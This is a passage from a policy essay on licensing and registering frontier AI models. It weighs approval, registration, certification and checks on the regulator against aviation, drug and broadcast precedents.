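Aircraft and drug approval also have weaknesses as a model for licensing AI. Engineers can use physics to predict much of how a wing will behave, but nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular illness, but a general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses. Amodei himself says that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. The industries these agencies regulate can also influence them. The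 FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Supporters of approval accept that it needs preparation. *Certified Safe* recommends that governments pursue several preliminary steps before applying approval rules to frontier models. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) finds that an approval system could keep dangerous models off the market, but that legislators designing it would have to anticipate lawsuits over free speech, administrative procedure and the Fourteenth Amendment.

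### Registration with duties

A government could also let developers go ahead without permission if they registered. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, made an early case for this, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) developed it into a plan for national databases of frontier models. A developer would tell the government a model’s size, the data and computing power used to make it, the tests run on it, and the risks the developer knew of, but would not have to pass any test.

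The most original part of the plan is its enforcement. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) compares it to the rule that employers must check whether a new worker has the right to work. Businesses that bought AI services would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so thousands of customers would help to police a few developers. Software might check a model's registration each time a customer's program sent the model a request. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and lawful commercial use would stop quickly.

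Registration avoids the delay that gives a licensing official so much power, because a developer does not have to wait for an answer. But suspending a registration has the same effect as revoking a licence, and would need the same limits. Hadfield would also keep the disclosures confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents the outside scrutiny that made the political advertising files effective. Registers can also become ineffective if officials do not enforce the rules. *Science* magazine reported in 2020 that the sponsors of almost 55 per cent of a sample of American clinical trials had broken the rules on reporting results to a federal database. Late sponsors risked daily fines, but officials had avoided punishing them.

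Canada's Online Streaming Act is the closest broadcast precedent. The payments it required stalled because of lawsuits, trade pressure and a change in government policy, which a licence might not have prevented.

Ball instead proposes a voluntary private certification scheme, supervised by government, that would protect developers who join from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. This protection would give AI developers the valuable privilege they otherwise lack. But the scheme would share ITV's problem, because a company would leave if the duties cost more than the protection was worth. People harmed by a customer's misuse could also lose the chance to sue the developer, and Anthropic's framework opposes any such immunity for companies that comply with federal rules.

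Registration backed by fines is enough for incident reports and basic information, where delay does limited damage, but advance approval makes more sense for a short list of catastrophic dangers.

### Checks on the regulator

WLBT lost its licence only after judges let viewers take part in the case. It is less obvious who could object to an AI licence. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so one person would struggle to show the particular injury that American courts require. Rival developers have the money and the motive to object, but they would object to safe models too. Assessors and employees know the most. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report dangers and let assessors publish their concerns. A law could go further and require the regulator to reply in writing within two weeks to any specific, sworn objection from an assessor, an employee or a state attorney general.

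Published reasons make it easier to detect favouritism. Under the June 2026 executive order, the government may ask for access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the threshold for covered models is classified and that the order contains no public criteria for choosing the partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government could publish its criteria and decisions while keeping the test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. The paper also proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money.

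Court review has to be fast to be useful. ABC waited just over three months from filing its lawsuit to winning an injunction, and a developer could fall behind its competitors in that time. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the regulator would have to sue before it could impose a penalty. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse if a court did not uphold it within a set period. Another option would let the regulator act only on listed violations, such as a missing assessment or an assessor's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of a model. This would make political retaliation harder to disguise, but officials could not act if the assessor missed something.

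All of these safeguards need staff, especially under a plan like OpenAI's, which would let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The number needed depends mostly on what counts as a new model. Suppose that five companies each release six models a year, and that testing one takes eight specialists six weeks. If each specialist works 46 weeks a year, the agency needs about 31 specialists. If it had to test every weekly update as thoroughly, it would need about 270. Even that would be a small staff for a federal agency, but the specialists could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.
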